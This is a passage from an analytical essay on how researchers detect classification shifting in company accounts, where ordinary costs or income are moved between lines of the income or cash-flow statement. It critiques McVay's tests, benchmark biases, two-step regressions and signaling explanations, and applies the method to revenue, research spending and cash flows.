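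Selection might explain the pattern, because companies with large special items are usually doing badly, and those that still meet a forecast may be the ones that had unusually good luck. McVay checked this by replacing "just met" with "met by any amount". Lucky companies should be common in that group too, but the interactions were no longer significant. This supports the view that narrowly reaching the target matters, although it doesn't prove that the companies would otherwise have missed.

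"Just met" is a loose marker, covering 20,606 of the 42,464 firm-years with a forecast (49%). Many of those companies probably didn't need any help to meet the forecast. If so, the companies that did need help moved more than the 4.2 cents suggests.

McVay expected the effect to be strongest among growth companies, because investors punish them severely for missing a forecast. She defined these as the fifth of companies with the highest ratio of market value to book value. For growth companies that just met the forecast, the slope was 16.2 cents per dollar of special items. For other companies that just met it, the slope was only 1.4 cents, no higher than for companies that didn't.

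The whole first-year interaction came from 4,800 firm-years at growth companies. McVay calls this strong evidence, but her regression has no separate slope for growth companies that did not narrowly meet the forecast. If special items are associated with higher residuals at growth companies in general, some of the 16.2 cents is unrelated to meeting the target.

The choice of target also affects whether a test detects relabeling. *Managing earnings using classification shifting*, which covers UK companies, found that managers were more likely to relabel recurring costs when this let them report a rise in core earnings. It found no evidence that they did so to avoid reporting a core loss. The paper suggests that credit rating agencies may penalize companies that hide losses this way. A test that looked only at loss avoidance would have missed the relabeling.

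### Why the pattern cannot convict one company

All four tests compare large numbers of companies. One standard deviation of special items is 11.4% of sales. At a slope of 0.022, a change of that size corresponds to a change in core earnings of 0.25% of sales. The standard deviation of the residuals is 14.8% of sales, about 59 times as large.

The adjusted R-squared follows from the same two numbers. Dividing 0.25 by 14.8 gives about 0.017, and squaring that gives about 0.0003, so special items account for about 0.03% of the variation in unexpected core earnings.

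A relationship this weak can still be statistically significant in a large enough sample. In a simple regression like this one, the t-statistic is roughly 0.017 times the square root of the number of firm-years. With 76,901 firm-years, it is about 4.7, close to McVay's 4.61. With 1,000, it would be about 0.5, too small to distinguish the pattern from chance. An investigator would need about 14,000 firm-years to reach a t-statistic of 2.

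A high residual at a single company is only weak evidence that it moved costs. Suppose that one company in ten moves costs worth 2% of sales, that the others move none, and that residuals follow a bell curve with McVay's standard deviation. If a company's residual were exactly two standard deviations above its benchmark, the chance that it had moved costs would rise only from 10% to about 13%. With a narrower curve that matches the middle half of McVay's residuals, the chance would rise to about 17%.

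The same problem appears at DXC, where the misclassification is known. For the quarter when DXC overstated its adjusted net income by at least $29 million, DXC Technology (2018) reported an adjusted operating profit of $799 million, or 15.9% of revenue. Revenue was therefore about $5.0 billion, and the $29 million was about 0.6% of it. An overstatement of that size would be too small to detect among McVay's annual residuals, although it was 5% of the profit figure that investors were watching.

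The SEC established its case against DXC from documents. One disputed cost was a consulting firm's work on research tax credits. The finance staff said the project would standardize how the merged company calculated these credits, which would have made it a merger cost. But the contract described a search for additional tax credits and included no standardization work, a mismatch that a residual could not have established.

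Cain and colleagues later tried to estimate the suspicious amount for each company directly. They predicted special items from business conditions such as losses, mergers and falling employment, rather than predicting core earnings, and treated any excess as opportunistic. By this method, about 60% of the special items in their sample were opportunistic. A stricter method, which counted only the part of special items that moved with unexpected performance in the years before, during and after the charge, gave 31%.

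Both figures are far above McVay's 2.2%, partly because they include costs that belonged in earlier or later years. The two methods also differed on which companies were responsible. Among firm-years with special items, the correlation between their estimates was only 0.357, so each explains about 13% of the variation in the other. Cain and colleagues accept that the simpler method produces false positives and that the stricter one may miss real cases. The stricter method also needs two more years of data, so investors can't use it when the accounts come out.

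The simpler estimate contains some information. Cain and colleagues found that 2.65% of the firm-years they examined were followed by a correction to the company's accounts that appeared to involve special items. A one-standard-deviation increase in opportunistic special items was associated with a 13% higher chance of such a correction, which would raise it to about 3.0%. That difference might help a regulator choose among thousands of companies, but it would be very weak evidence against any one of them.

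Courts face the same difficulty with scientific evidence. In *Group to Individual (G2i) Inference in Scientific Expert Testimony*, Faigman, Monahan and Slobogin (2014) distinguish "framework" evidence about a general pattern from "diagnostic" evidence that a particular case is an instance of it. Research can establish that benzene causes leukemia without establishing that it caused a particular plaintiff's leukemia. McVay's tests are framework evidence that companies use special items to hide ordinary costs, while the consulting contract is diagnostic evidence about DXC.

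### The four tests without accounting terms

The tests need a benchmark for each reporter's results, a record of how much each reporter put in the flexible category, and data from at least two periods.

1. Check whether reporters that put more into the flexible category beat their benchmarks by more.
2. Check whether the advantage disappears in the next period. Look separately at reporters that keep using the category heavily, because they may be moving the same outcomes again.
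3. Repeat both checks with an excluded category that could not have absorbed the unwelcome outcomes. A police force might hide a burglary under trespass, but not under drunk driving. If the pattern appears there too, something other than reclassification is probably causing it.
4. Check whether the pattern is stronger among reporters that only just met the target, especially those with the most to lose by missing it. Then compare them with reporters that met it comfortably, to make sure that good performance isn't the explanation.

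## Ruling out a signal created by the model or by honest classification

All four of McVay's tests use residuals from the same kind of benchmark, so one fault in its design could affect all of them. Honest companies might also produce part of the pattern by putting their most temporary costs in special items, which is what the category is for. McVay's own paper contained the first evidence against her result, and researchers have argued about both possibilities since 2006.

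### How a special charge can create the signal

McVay refitted her benchmark in three other ways to see how much depended on its accruals. In one version she subtracted a rough estimate of noncash special items from accruals. In another she replaced accruals with core earnings minus operating cash flow, which a write-off cannot affect. In the last she left accruals out.

| Accruals in the benchmark | Unexpected core earnings this year, per dollar of special items | Unexpected change next year |
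|---|---|---|
| Full measure (main version) | +2.2 cents | −1.0 cents |
| Minus non-cash special items | −3.2 cents | +1.0 cents |
| Core earnings minus operating cash flow | −6.9 cents | +5.2 cents |
| None | −17.4 cents | +6.0 cents |

The full measure gives the pattern that reclassification would produce, but the other three give the opposite pattern. Every figure in the table is statistically significant. Adding accruals moves the first slope by 19.6 cents and leaves it at 2.2 cents, so an error of about one-ninth in that adjustment would erase the result.

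There is good reason to suspect such an error, because special items are part of net income and so can also affect accruals. When a company writes down a factory by 5, its net income falls by 5 and no cash leaves, so its accruals also fall by 5. The benchmark treats the lower accruals as a sign of a bad year and lowers the company's expected core earnings. If the write-down has little to do with this year's trading, the company then beats its benchmark without reclassifying any costs.

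The invented company in the earlier residual example had accruals of −10% of sales and expected core earnings of 7.8% of sales. Suppose it reports core earnings of exactly 7.8% but writes down a factory by 5% of sales. Its accruals fall to −15%, and with a coefficient of 0.18, its expected core earnings fall by 0.9% of sales, to 6.9%. Its residual is now 0.9% of sales, or 18 cents for each dollar of the charge.

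The same write-down also creates a false reversal. In the model of the change, the previous year's accruals have a coefficient of −0.15, so this year's lower accruals raise next year's expected improvement by 0.75% of sales. If trading continues as before, the company's actual improvement falls short of the expected one by that amount. The reversal test therefore cannot rule out this bias.

Companies tend to write down factories in bad years, so the benchmark should fall somewhat. McVay points out that the bias depends on whether special charges and ordinary accruals are equally good indicators of performance, because her formula gives both the same weight. If a special charge is a weaker indicator, the benchmark falls too far.

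Leaving accruals out creates a different problem. Companies with large special items are often having a terrible year, and last year's core earnings don't show how terrible it is, so a benchmark without accruals is too high for them. They fall short of it this year and recover next year, which would explain the −17.4 and +6.0 cents even if some of them had moved costs.

McVay tested this explanation by separating companies with negative core earnings from the rest. Without accruals in the benchmark, the slope was −15.2 cents for companies with negative core earnings and +4.1 cents for the others. She takes this as support for her view that poor performance was hiding the shifting. But the test is less convincing because it splits companies by reported core earnings, which shifting inflates. A company with a benchmark below zero can enter the non-negative group only by beating its benchmark.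 Companies with large special items are more likely to have such low benchmarks, so the split could produce a positive slope even without shifting.

A benchmark in any field can have this fault if one of its inputs includes the flexible category. Suppose an analyst predicts a police force's burglaries from its total recorded crime. A real increase in trespassing raises the total, which raises the predicted number of burglaries. The force then records fewer burglaries than predicted and a lot of trespassing, even though its officers labeled every incident correctly.

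### What survives among the shiftable items

The sample of 190 firm-years in which McVay separated shiftable charges from write-offs and losses on asset sales holds up better. She repeated that test with the same four treatments of accruals:

| Accruals in the benchmark | Shiftable items, this year | Shiftable items, next year | Other items, this year | Other items, next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
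| Full measure | +26.8 cents | −13.2 cents | +2.4 cents | +18.1 cents |
| Minus non-cash special items | +19.8 cents | −13.3 cents | −3.6 cents | +21.8 cents |
| Core earnings minus operating cash flow | +9.9 cents | −20.6 cents | −33.8 cents | +25.2 cents |
| None | +9.2 cents | −26.3 cents | −29.3 cents | +27.6 cents |

The shiftable items have the expected signs in every row. The first-year gain is no longer clearly distinguishable from zero in the last two rows, where the t-statistics are 1.69 and 1.44. The reversal is significant in every row and largest when the benchmark contains no accruals. Special charges inside accruals cannot have caused that reversal, and the usual recovery of struggling companies would have pushed the figure up instead of down.

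This is the paper's best evidence that the accrual problem did not create the whole result. It doesn't show how much in costs the companies moved, because the first-year estimate ranges from 9 to 27 cents per dollar depending on the benchmark. In the last row, the reversal is almost three times the gain, and moving costs would not produce that on its own.

The write-offs are harder to interpret. They usually involve no cash, so a bias from including special charges in accruals should be at least as clear for write-offs as for restructuring costs. With the full measure, write-offs had almost no effect on this year's residuals. But the −29.3 cents in the last row suggests that companies with large write-offs were also performing very badly, which could have cancelled the bias.

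Another study may show signs of the bias. *Do financially distressed firms misclassify core expenses* applied McVay's method to US companies from 1989 to 2010 and concluded that managers of distressed companies moved core expenses into goodwill impairments and write-downs, as well as restructuring and settlement costs. Managers have little room to record ordinary costs as goodwill impairments, so a signal in that category, among companies already doing badly, looks more like a fault in the benchmark than like reclassification.

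The results for companies that narrowly met analysts' forecasts also partly hold without accruals. Their slope was still 4.8 cents higher than for the others, but it was −17.5 cents overall. So these companies differed in the expected direction, but the figures no longer give a usable estimate of how much they moved.

### Benchmarks designed to avoid the accrual problem

In the subtitle of their preprint *Classification Shifting and Special Items*, Barua and Cready ask whether the evidence reflects earnings management or "a Research Design Consequence". Both later worked on a benchmark that does not depend on the accruals in special items. Fan, Barua and colleagues (2010) applied this benchmark to quarterly results in *Managing Earnings Using Classification Shifting: Evidence from Quarterly Special Items* (not the UK study with the same main title). They found that shifting was more likely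 in the fourth quarter than in the other three.

By the fourth quarter, managers know how close they are to the year's target and have one last chance to reach it. A benchmark error that was the same in every quarter would not make the fourth quarter differ from the others. An error could still do so if companies record different kinds of special items at year end, for example after an annual review of what their assets are worth.

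Fan and colleagues also found more evidence of shifting when managers seemed to have little room left to manipulate accruals. We would expect this if managers choose between methods, because a manager who can no longer push an expense into next year has more reason to move it to another line of this year's income statement. *Earnings Management Constraints and Classification Shifting* describes managers as weighing the drawbacks, constraints and timing of moving expenses between periods, changing real spending, and moving items within the income statement.

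Nagar and Sen's benchmark, which allows for real spending cuts, explained and forecast core earnings better than McVay's. They attribute her larger estimates to weak controls for performance and to struggling companies that were likely in the sample. They also used the separate types of special items that the Compustat database began reporting in 2001, and found that shifting continued through 2010 and grew.

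Abdalla and Clubb test the accrual problem most directly. Their model checks whether including accruals biases the estimate while controlling for other sources of error. They rejected the hypothesis of bias and still found strong evidence of shifting. Their estimates also successfully forecast later earnings, which counts against a benchmark error, because a residual that comes only from a faulty benchmark doesn't reflect a real expense that could recur the next year.

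McVay found weak evidence that investors were surprised when the shifted costs recurred, but Abdalla and Clubb found share prices broadly consistent with investors understanding those costs. If so, managers may be shifting costs to meet a target even though investors partly recognize the shifting.

Three revised benchmarks, each aimed at a different weakness, still detect shifting, so special charges inside accruals are unlikely to have created the entire signal. The evidence for any particular amount of shifting is much weaker, and I would not treat 2.2% as a reliable estimate of the share of companies' special items that is really ordinary costs.

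In *Identifying classification shifting using Bayesian latent method*, Mamatzakis and Tsionas (2025) estimate the residual differently. They treat unexpected core earnings as a latent variable, one that can't be observed directly and has to be inferred from other data. Their model allows part of one year's value to carry over into the next. It uses particle filtering, a method that keeps many guesses about the hidden value and gives more weight to those that best fit each new year's data.

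Suppose that a company's unexpected core earnings were 2% of sales last year and that 80% of that normally carries over. The model would predict 1.6% this year from last year's figure. If the actual figure were 1.7%, only 0.1% of sales would be new. An ordinary residual combines the new part with the part carried over.

In an international sample, Mamatzakis and Tsionas found both classification shifting and strong persistence in unexpected core earnings. The effect of a country's legal framework varied between samples. Even a better estimate of the hidden value cannot show whether the persistence came from lasting improvements or from firms reclassifying costs every year.

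### The error from using two regressions

McVay fitted a benchmark, then fitted a line relating its residuals to special items. Chen, Hribar and Melessa (2018), in *Incorrect Inferences When Using Residuals as Dependent Variables*, showed that this common procedure usually gives biased coefficients and standard errors (the typical size of an estimate's chance error). The bias can hide a real effect or create a false one, and its size depends on how strongly the explanatory variables are correlated.

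An example with four invented companies shows the problem. A company in trouble earns 5 less than a healthy one, and every company hides 50 cents of ordinary costs in each dollar of special items.

| Company | In trouble? | Special items | Core earnings | Benchmark | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | 0 | 10 | 10.5 | −0.5 |
| B | No | 2 | 11 | 10.5 | +0.5 |
| C | Yes | 2 | 6 | 6.5 | −0.5 |
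| D | Yes | 4 | 7 | 6.5 | +0.5 |

The first regression predicts core earnings from whether a company is in trouble, so each company's benchmark is the average core earnings of its group. The second regression relates the residuals to special items. From company A to company D, special items rise by 4 and the residual rises by 1. B and C lie midway between them, and their residuals average zero. The slope is therefore 0.25, half the true figure.

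The benchmark absorbed the missing half. Companies in trouble have special items that are 2 larger on average, so hidden costs raise their average core earnings by 1. The first regression does not include special items, so it estimates that trouble lowers core earnings by only 4 instead of 5, and the residuals leave out that part of the hidden costs.

A single regression that includes both trouble and special items fixes the problem. It compares B with A and D with C, holding trouble constant within each pair. In both pairs, an extra 2 of special items comes with an extra 1 of core earnings, so the slope is the correct 0.5.

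When the second regression has only one explanatory variable, the relationship is:

two-step slope = single-regression slope × (1 − R²)

Here R² is the share of the variation in special items that the benchmark's inputs explain, which is one-half in the example. In McVay's data, the correlation between special items and current accruals is −0.62, which gives an R² of about 0.39 if accruals are the only input. Her 2.2 cents would then correspond to about 3.6 cents in a single regression. This is a rough guide, because her benchmark has other inputs and she fitted it separately for each industry and year.

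McVay added no controls to her second regression because the benchmark had already used them. As the example shows, using controls only in the benchmark isn't enough when special items are correlated with them. In her main test, the resulting error probably made shifting look smaller.

The error is more dangerous when the second regression contains several variables, as in her comparison of shiftable and other items. Suppose two kinds of special items vary equally and are uncorrelated with each other, but each has a correlation of 0.6 with the benchmark's only input. Each dollar of the first kind includes 10 cents of misclassified ordinary costs, and the second kind includes none. The two-step procedure gives slopes of 6.4 cents for the first and −3.6 cents for the second. If the second kind's correlation with the input were −0.6, its slope would be +3.6 cents, and it would falsely appear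 to include ordinary costs. A single regression would correctly give 10 cents and zero in both cases.

The standard errors can also mislead. In one simulation in *Two-step regressions in accounting research*, the two-step estimates typically varied by 0.015 from sample to sample, but the procedure reported an average standard error of 0.120. An investigator using it would miss many real effects. In a different simulation, *Generated Independent*, the two-step procedure reported a significant effect slightly more often than the single regression, in 21% of samples compared with 17.3%.

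Ecologists have made the same mistake. *On the misuse of residuals in ecology* reports that 8% of the papers in the *Journal of Animal Ecology* in 1999 compared groups by analyzing residuals from an earlier regression.

According to Liu Guanchun's summary on a Caixin blog, researchers can also correct the problem by keeping the residual as the outcome and including every explanatory variable from both steps in the second regression. The bias remains if they use only the size of the residual or only residuals above zero, and Liu recommends a single equation in those cases. Screens for reclassification can have this bias because they often keep only the reporters that did better than expected.

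Including both accruals and special items in a single regression does not solve the accrual problem. In the factory example, the write-down lowered accruals without affecting trading, so the regression would give special items a positive coefficient to offset the fall in accruals, even though no cost had been reclassified.

### What honest companies would report

Companies tend to report losses as special items and gains as part of core earnings. *A Theory of Classification* argues that truthful companies would do this to signal persistence, meaning how long each gain or loss is likely to last, although many researchers have treated the asymmetry as evidence of manipulation.

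In the paper's model, a company has several gains and losses of equal size and reports every amount truthfully. It knows how long each will last but cannot prove this to investors. It chooses a cut-off, then puts the more lasting items in core earnings and the rest in special items. An auditor cannot measure how long an item will last, but can tell which of two items is likely to last longer. If the company calls one item special, it must therefore also call every less lasting item special. The paper calls this rule coherence.

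A hypothetical company has one gain and one loss of $1 million each, and a discount rate of 10%. An item is worth $1 million if it occurs only once and $11 million if it continues forever. If every value in between is equally likely, the shorter-lived of the two items is worth about $4.3 million on average, and the longer-lived one about $7.7 million.

If the gain is more lasting than the loss, the company puts the gain in core earnings and the loss in special items, and investors value the pair at about +$3.3 million. If the loss is more lasting, coherence prevents the company from classifying them this way, and investors value the pair at −$3.3 million. Since this company gains nothing by putting the loss in core earnings and the gain in special items, it may put both in the same category. Special losses are then more common than special gains, even though every company has followed the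 rule.

The paper also compares coherence with a bright-line rule, a fixed limit on how lasting a special item can be. Under a bright line, investors learn which side of the limit an item falls on, but not how it compares with other items on the same side. With more than seven items, they learn more from a full ranking than from a bright line. With 20 items, their average squared valuation error is about 2.6 times as large under the bright line. Two categories cannot always convey the full ranking, but the paper concludes that the loss is small and that regulators should not assume flexible classification is harmful.

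### Which of McVay's findings signaling explains

The asymmetry between gains and losses does not affect McVay's four tests, because she set special gains to zero and studied only special items that reduced income. Signaling can still explain her first result. Suppose the toy company's core expenses of 90 include 3 of flood repairs. If it honestly reports the repairs as special, its core earnings rise from 10 to 13 and its special items rise from 2 to 5, just as they would if it had moved 3 of wages into special items.

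If there is no flood the next year, core earnings stay at 13, whereas they would fall back to 10 if the company had moved wages. The reversal McVay found is therefore evidence against the simplest version of the signaling account.

Honest classification can explain a partial reversal more easily than a full one. A company can classify costs coherently and still choose a new cut-off every year, so it could honestly call a cost that lasts two years special in the first year and core in the second. This is a weaker explanation for why the whole gain reversed, on average, at companies with no new special item. If the benchmark is right, much of what those companies had called special was not temporary.

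The model also contains no forecast to beat. Its companies want the highest valuation they can get, so nothing in the model would make the slope steeper among those that met a forecast exactly or by one cent. A company that was one cent short could, however, choose a more generous cut-off and still follow the coherence rule. This would be legitimate under the model but would still be reclassification, because the company would have met the target by changing a label.

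Borden's marketing bill was not classified coherently. Marketing recurs every year, so a company that classifies coherently would not call it special while leaving less lasting costs in core earnings. *A Theory of Classification* concludes that, apart from isolated examples, "classification shifting is not earnings management". That conclusion is stronger than the model supports, because the model assumes that every company classifies coherently. It can show that honest companies would produce the asymmetry, but not that real companies are honest.

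The paper also relies on studies in which stricter audits and stronger corporate governance seem to reduce accrual manipulation but have no consistent effect on classification. It takes this as a sign that there is little manipulation of classification to stop. But we would see the same results if auditors paid little attention to classification, as McVay suspected and as happened with DXC's cost spreadsheets.

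*Signaling Firm Performance Through Financial Statement Presentation* (Riedl and Srinivasan, 2010) provides the other empirical support. It compares special items that companies showed on a separate line of the income statement with those they combined with another line and disclosed only in the footnotes. It uses measures of persistence to test whether this choice reflected economic performance or opportunism. According to *A Theory of Classification*, signaling explained the choice better than deception did.

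Riedl and Srinivasan's finding is compatible with McVay's because it is about where companies display special items, while McVay's is about what companies put in them. Companies can make these choices separately. In 2001, Cisco included a $2.77 billion inventory write-off in its cost of goods sold but excluded it from the adjusted earnings in its press release. A company could also display a restructuring charge prominently for honest reasons, even if the charge included ordinary wages.

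### A checklist of rival explanations

| Rival explanation | How it imitates reclassification | Test that separates them |
|---|---|---|
| The flexible category affects an input to the benchmark | An honest charge lowers the benchmark, and can create a false reversal too | Rebuild the benchmark from inputs that the category cannot affect, then repeat both tests |
| The benchmark handles poor performance badly | Struggling reporters use the category more and also have unusual residuals | Compare items that could hide ordinary costs with items that could not, among reporters doing equally badly |
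| The investigator used two regressions | The second regression can give an effect to an item that has none | Put the benchmark's inputs and the flexible category in one regression |
| The reporter cut spending for a year | Performance rises and then falls back | Check payments and activity. A real cut reduces them, while a moved cost still has to be paid |
| The reporter made a lasting improvement | Performance stays above the benchmark, as it does when someone moves the same costs every year | Examine what is in the category each year, and look for a fall when its use stops |
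| The excluded outcomes were truly temporary | Performance and use of the category rise together | See whether the same kinds of outcome return the next year |
| The reporter chose a generous but consistent cut-off | More outcomes qualify for the category | Rank a sample of outcomes by how lasting they are, and look for less lasting ones that the reporter still counted. If there are none, check whether the cut-off moves when the reporter is just short of the target |

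## Adapting the earnings test to other items and choosing where to look

When a company hides wages in a restructuring charge, the charge grows, so McVay looked for a positive link between special items and unexpected core earnings. But when a company counts rental income as sales, it shrinks the category that income came from, so the link should be negative. The benchmark must also change to predict whichever figure the company wants to inflate.

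| What the company moves | Figure to predict | Category to compare it with | Slope this year | Slope next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary costs into special items or discontinued losses | Core earnings | Special items or discontinued losses | + | − |
| Non-operating income into revenue | Operating revenue | Non-operating income | − | + |
| Ordinary costs into research spending | Research spending | Other operating expenses | − | + |
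| Operating payments into investing payments | Operating cash flow | Investing payments | + | − |

Each slope relates the unexpected result to the comparison category. The signs for next year assume that the company stops moving the item.

### Other income reported as sales

Companies have some choice about what counts as revenue. The clothing retailer Next included rental income in its top line in 2012, while the supermarket chain Morrisons reported its own as other operating income in 2013. Malikov, Manson and Coakley (2017), in *Earnings management using classification shifting of revenues*, tested whether UK companies exploit this choice, using 12,804 firm-years from 1995 to 2014. Their benchmark is:

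ORₜ/Aₜ₋₁ = a₀ + a₁(1/Aₜ₋₁) + a₂(ORₜ₋₁/Aₜ₋₂) + a₃MTBₜ₋₁ + a₄(ARₜ₋₁/Aₜ₋₂) + a₅(ARₜ/Aₜ₋₁) + eₜ

OR is operating revenue, A is total assets and AR is unpaid customer bills. MTB is the ratio of market value to book value, which allows for growth prospects. Malikov and his co-authors then related the residual, or unexpected revenue, to non-operating income such as interest, rent and gains on asset sales. The slope was −0.373 (t = −6.20), so each extra dollar of non-operating income came with 37 cents less unexpected revenue.

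That doesn't mean companies moved 37% of their non-operating income. Suppose every company moved 60% of it into revenue. A company with 5 would move 3 and report the other 2, while a company with 10 would move 6 and report 4. The second company would report more non-operating income and also have more unexpected revenue, so the slope would be positive. The test can detect the practice only if companies differ a lot in the share they move.

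The strongest rival explanation is that struggling companies sell off businesses, which produces gains on the sales and reduces revenue. Most of the pattern came from the fifth of firm-years with the most non-operating income, where revenue was below the benchmark by an average of 2.1% of assets. In each of the other four fifths, average revenue was between 0.1% of assets below the benchmark and 1.3% above it. Malikov and colleagues acknowledge that companies in the top group may have been restructuring.

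They tried to rule this out with a reversal test, and took a slope of −0.132 the next year as evidence of reversal. But reversal should produce a positive slope. Suppose two companies each have sales of 100 and rent of 5. One moves 3 of rent into sales and reports 103 and 2, while the other reports 100 and 5. When the first company stops, its reported sales fall by 3 and the other's don't change, so sales fall at the company that had reported less non-operating income. A negative slope means that sales did worse at companies with more non-operating income, as they would at companies selling off businesses. The second-year result therefore fits the rival explanation better than it fits reclassification.

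*Earnings and cash flow management using classification shifting* (Vernando and Mustakini, 2025) reviews 92 articles and concludes that researchers still need to validate the revenue methods to establish whether such shifting can influence investors' valuations.

### Costs placed in discontinued operations

A discontinued operation is a business that a company has sold or is getting rid of. The company reports its results separately, so a loss there doesn't reduce core earnings. The test needs only one change from McVay's:

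unexpected core earnings = α₀ + α₁ × (discontinued losses / sales) + error

*Earnings management using discontinued operations* (Barua, Lin and Sbaraglia, 2010) used a similar method and found evidence that US companies moved operating expenses into loss-making discontinued operations, and did so to meet analysts' forecasts. *Classification shifting using discontinued operations and impact on core earnings* reached a similar conclusion from a much smaller sample of 317 firm-years at 48 Japanese companies.

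There is evidence of classification shifting for loss-making operations but not for profitable ones. Kaplan, Kenchington and Wenzel (2020), in *The Valuation of Discontinued Operations and Its Effect on Classification Shifting*, attribute the difference to buyers, who are likely to value a profitable operation's earnings more highly. Shifting extra costs to it could then lower its sale price.

A mismatch in the data could produce the same asymmetry. Suppose a division has sales of 20 and loses 2, while the rest of the company has sales of 80 and earns 8. Last year's core earnings included the division and were 6% of sales. This year the company reports the division as discontinued, and core earnings are 10% of the remaining sales. A benchmark based on last year's 6% will be too low, and the company will beat it without moving any costs. If the division had been more profitable than the rest,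 the benchmark would have been too high. An investigator should use last year's figures restated without the division.

Even then, dropping a failing business may actually improve the remaining businesses, perhaps because managers have more time for them, so the investigator still needs the reversal test.

### Ordinary costs labeled as research

Research and development is a core expense, so labeling office costs as research leaves core earnings unchanged, and McVay's benchmark cannot detect it. Companies may still benefit, because investors tend to regard research as an investment. The SEC found that MaxWorldwide had classified $26 million of regular operating expense as research over 2001 and 2002, when it had no real research expense.

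Shen (2013), in *Over-Reporting of R&D by Classification Shifting within Core Earnings*, studied US companies from 1975 to 2011 whose research spending exceeded 0.5% of sales. She predicted the change in each company's research spending from its past research, profits, cash flows, other investments, debt and share returns, then fitted:

unexpected change in research = β × change in other operating expenses + controls + error

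The slope was −0.011 across all companies and −0.064 among larger ones. When other expenses fell by a dollar, research spending rose by 1.1 cents more than expected, or 6.4 cents at the larger companies.

A fixed budget would also produce a negative slope, since more money for research would leave less for everything else. Shen ran the same test on production and administrative costs, and both slopes were positive, which counts against a fixed budget. The research pattern also reversed the following year. But a company might really have moved engineers from customer support to a one-year research project, and its accounts would look the same as if it had only relabeled their pay. Project records and timesheets could help distinguish a real move from a relabeling.

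Shen expected that production costs would be harder to pass off as research than administrative costs, and found a much weaker link for them. But *The Impact of R&D Classification Shifting in High-Technology Industries* found that companies moved production costs into research to meet targets for gross margin (sales minus production costs, as a share of sales). So production costs are not a safe negative control in those industries. The thesis also found that the relabeled spending did not lead to innovation. This evidence is useful because it comes from a source other than the expense labels.

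Tax rules also give companies a motive to relabel expenses. China gave large tax cuts to companies whose research spending passed a threshold, and *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues) estimated that 24.2% of reported research spending was relabeled expenses.

### Cash flows in the wrong section

A cash-flow statement divides payments and receipts into operating, investing and financing. If a company records 3 of routine maintenance as investment, its operating cash flow rises by 3, its investing payments rise by 3, and its total cash stays the same. As one of their controls, Malikov and colleagues used a formula that could serve as the benchmark here:

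operating cash flow / A = a₀ + a₁(1/A) + a₂(sales / A) + a₃(change in sales / A) + error

A is total assets a year earlier. An investigator would check whether the residual rises with investing payments. It could rise without any misclassification if companies buy vans instead of renting them, because the purchase is an investing payment and the rent was an operating one. In a single case, the investigator could rule this in or out by looking for the vans. The equivalent for financing is a loan recorded as an operating receipt, and the investigator would check whether the company has to repay it.

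Some of these choices are legitimate. In 2006, Deutsche Telekom counted dividends it received as operating cash, which international standards allowed. Vernando and Mustakini conclude that future work should rule out other mechanisms that affect abnormal operating cash flow.

### Following incentives and constraints

Which companies to examine depends on what relabeling could achieve. McVay found the strongest pattern at companies that narrowly met a forecast. Relabeling costs as research cannot help a company meet a profit forecast, but it can make a miss look like the result of investing in the future. Shen found that the slope was 3.4 cents per dollar more negative at companies that missed their forecasts. Skaife, Swenson and Wangerin, whose work Shen summarizes, also found more unexplained research spending at companies that just missed. Shen found a stronger pattern, too, when managers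 aged 63 or over were retiring that year, perhaps because they would be gone when the promised research failed to pay off.

Incentives are a poor guide to where to look when a rival explanation applies to the same companies. Malikov and colleagues found more apparent revenue shifting at loss-making and slow-growing companies, and argue that these have more to gain or face less monitoring. But these companies are also the most likely to be selling off businesses, which could also explain the pattern. A one-cent miss is a better place to look, since a company that misses by a cent probably differs little from one that doesn't.

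Companies with little room left to manipulate accruals are another place to look for relabeling. Past accrual manipulation tends to leave a company with high net operating assets, since inflated sales, for example, stay on the balance sheet as unpaid customer bills. This makes it harder to inflate accruals again. Shen found more apparent relabeling at companies whose net operating assets were above their industry's median, although the difference was significant only when she studied changes in spending, not levels. This agrees with the earlier findings on special items, including the concentration of shifting in the fourth quarter.

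### When companies use both methods

Eilifsen and Knivsflå, in *Core earnings management*, examined how companies combine the two methods before large share issues and acquisitions, when high earnings can get them a better price. They used 1,969 firm-years from 285 companies on the Oslo stock exchange between 2000 and 2015. To avoid the bias from special charges inside accruals, their benchmark left out current accruals and used share returns to control for performance.

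Before a large issue, unexpected core earnings rose by an extra 6.8 cents per dollar of special items. The extra rise was 11.7 cents at companies with low unexpected accruals and about −1 cent at those in the top quarter for unexpected accruals. That looks like substitution between reclassification and accruals, though the difference was only weakly significant (p = 0.088).

The averages concealed a difference between auditors. The Big 4 are Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC:

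| Extra slope before a large issue | Low unexpected accruals | High unexpected accruals |
|---|---|---|
| Clients of Big 4 auditors | +10.3 cents | 0.0 cents |
| Clients of other auditors | −39.8 cents | +32.1 cents |

Big 4 clients seemed to use either accrual manipulation or shifting, while clients of smaller auditors seemed to use both or neither. Clients of industry specialists (auditors that earned more than half of an industry's audit fees) resembled Big 4 clients. Eilifsen and Knivsflå suggest that strong auditors who prevent accrual manipulation may tolerate shifting, because accounting standards are permissive about labels and regulators scrutinize them less.

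The result for smaller auditors is fragile. It comes from 180 firm-years, of which only 40 had a specialist auditor. For that small group, the estimates imply that companies with low unexpected accruals hid more than $2 of ordinary costs in each dollar of special items, which is impossible. The estimate of −39.8 cents was also no longer statistically significant when Eilifsen and Knivsflå allowed for lasting differences between companies in a related version of the model.

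Still, an investigator shouldn't clear a company because its accruals look normal. If the two methods are substitutes, normal accruals are a reason to check the labels more closely.

### Do auditors and governance prevent it?

Eilifsen and Knivsflå also summarize earlier work by Abernathy and colleagues, Behn and colleagues, Haw and colleagues, and Siu and Faff. The findings conflict:

| Evidence | Large auditors | Industry specialists |
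|---|---|---|
| Abernathy and colleagues | No clear link | Less shifting |
| Behn and colleagues, US companies | Less shifting | Less shifting |
| Behn and colleagues, international sample | Little effect | No effect |
| Haw and colleagues, East Asia | Less shifting where legal institutions were strong | |
| Siu and Faff, companies issuing shares | | More shifting |

The studies they cite found less shifting where investor protection or internal governance was strong, and more at companies with a controlling shareholder. But *A Theory of Classification* concluded from its own reading of the literature that governance has no consistent effect.

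Part of the conflict may arise because companies that plan to shift costs choose auditors who won't object. Those auditors' clients would then shift more costs even if the auditors had no influence on them. Vernando and Mustakini don't settle the question in their review, but they call on researchers to address this kind of problem, known as endogeneity.

### How new rules change the opportunity and the data

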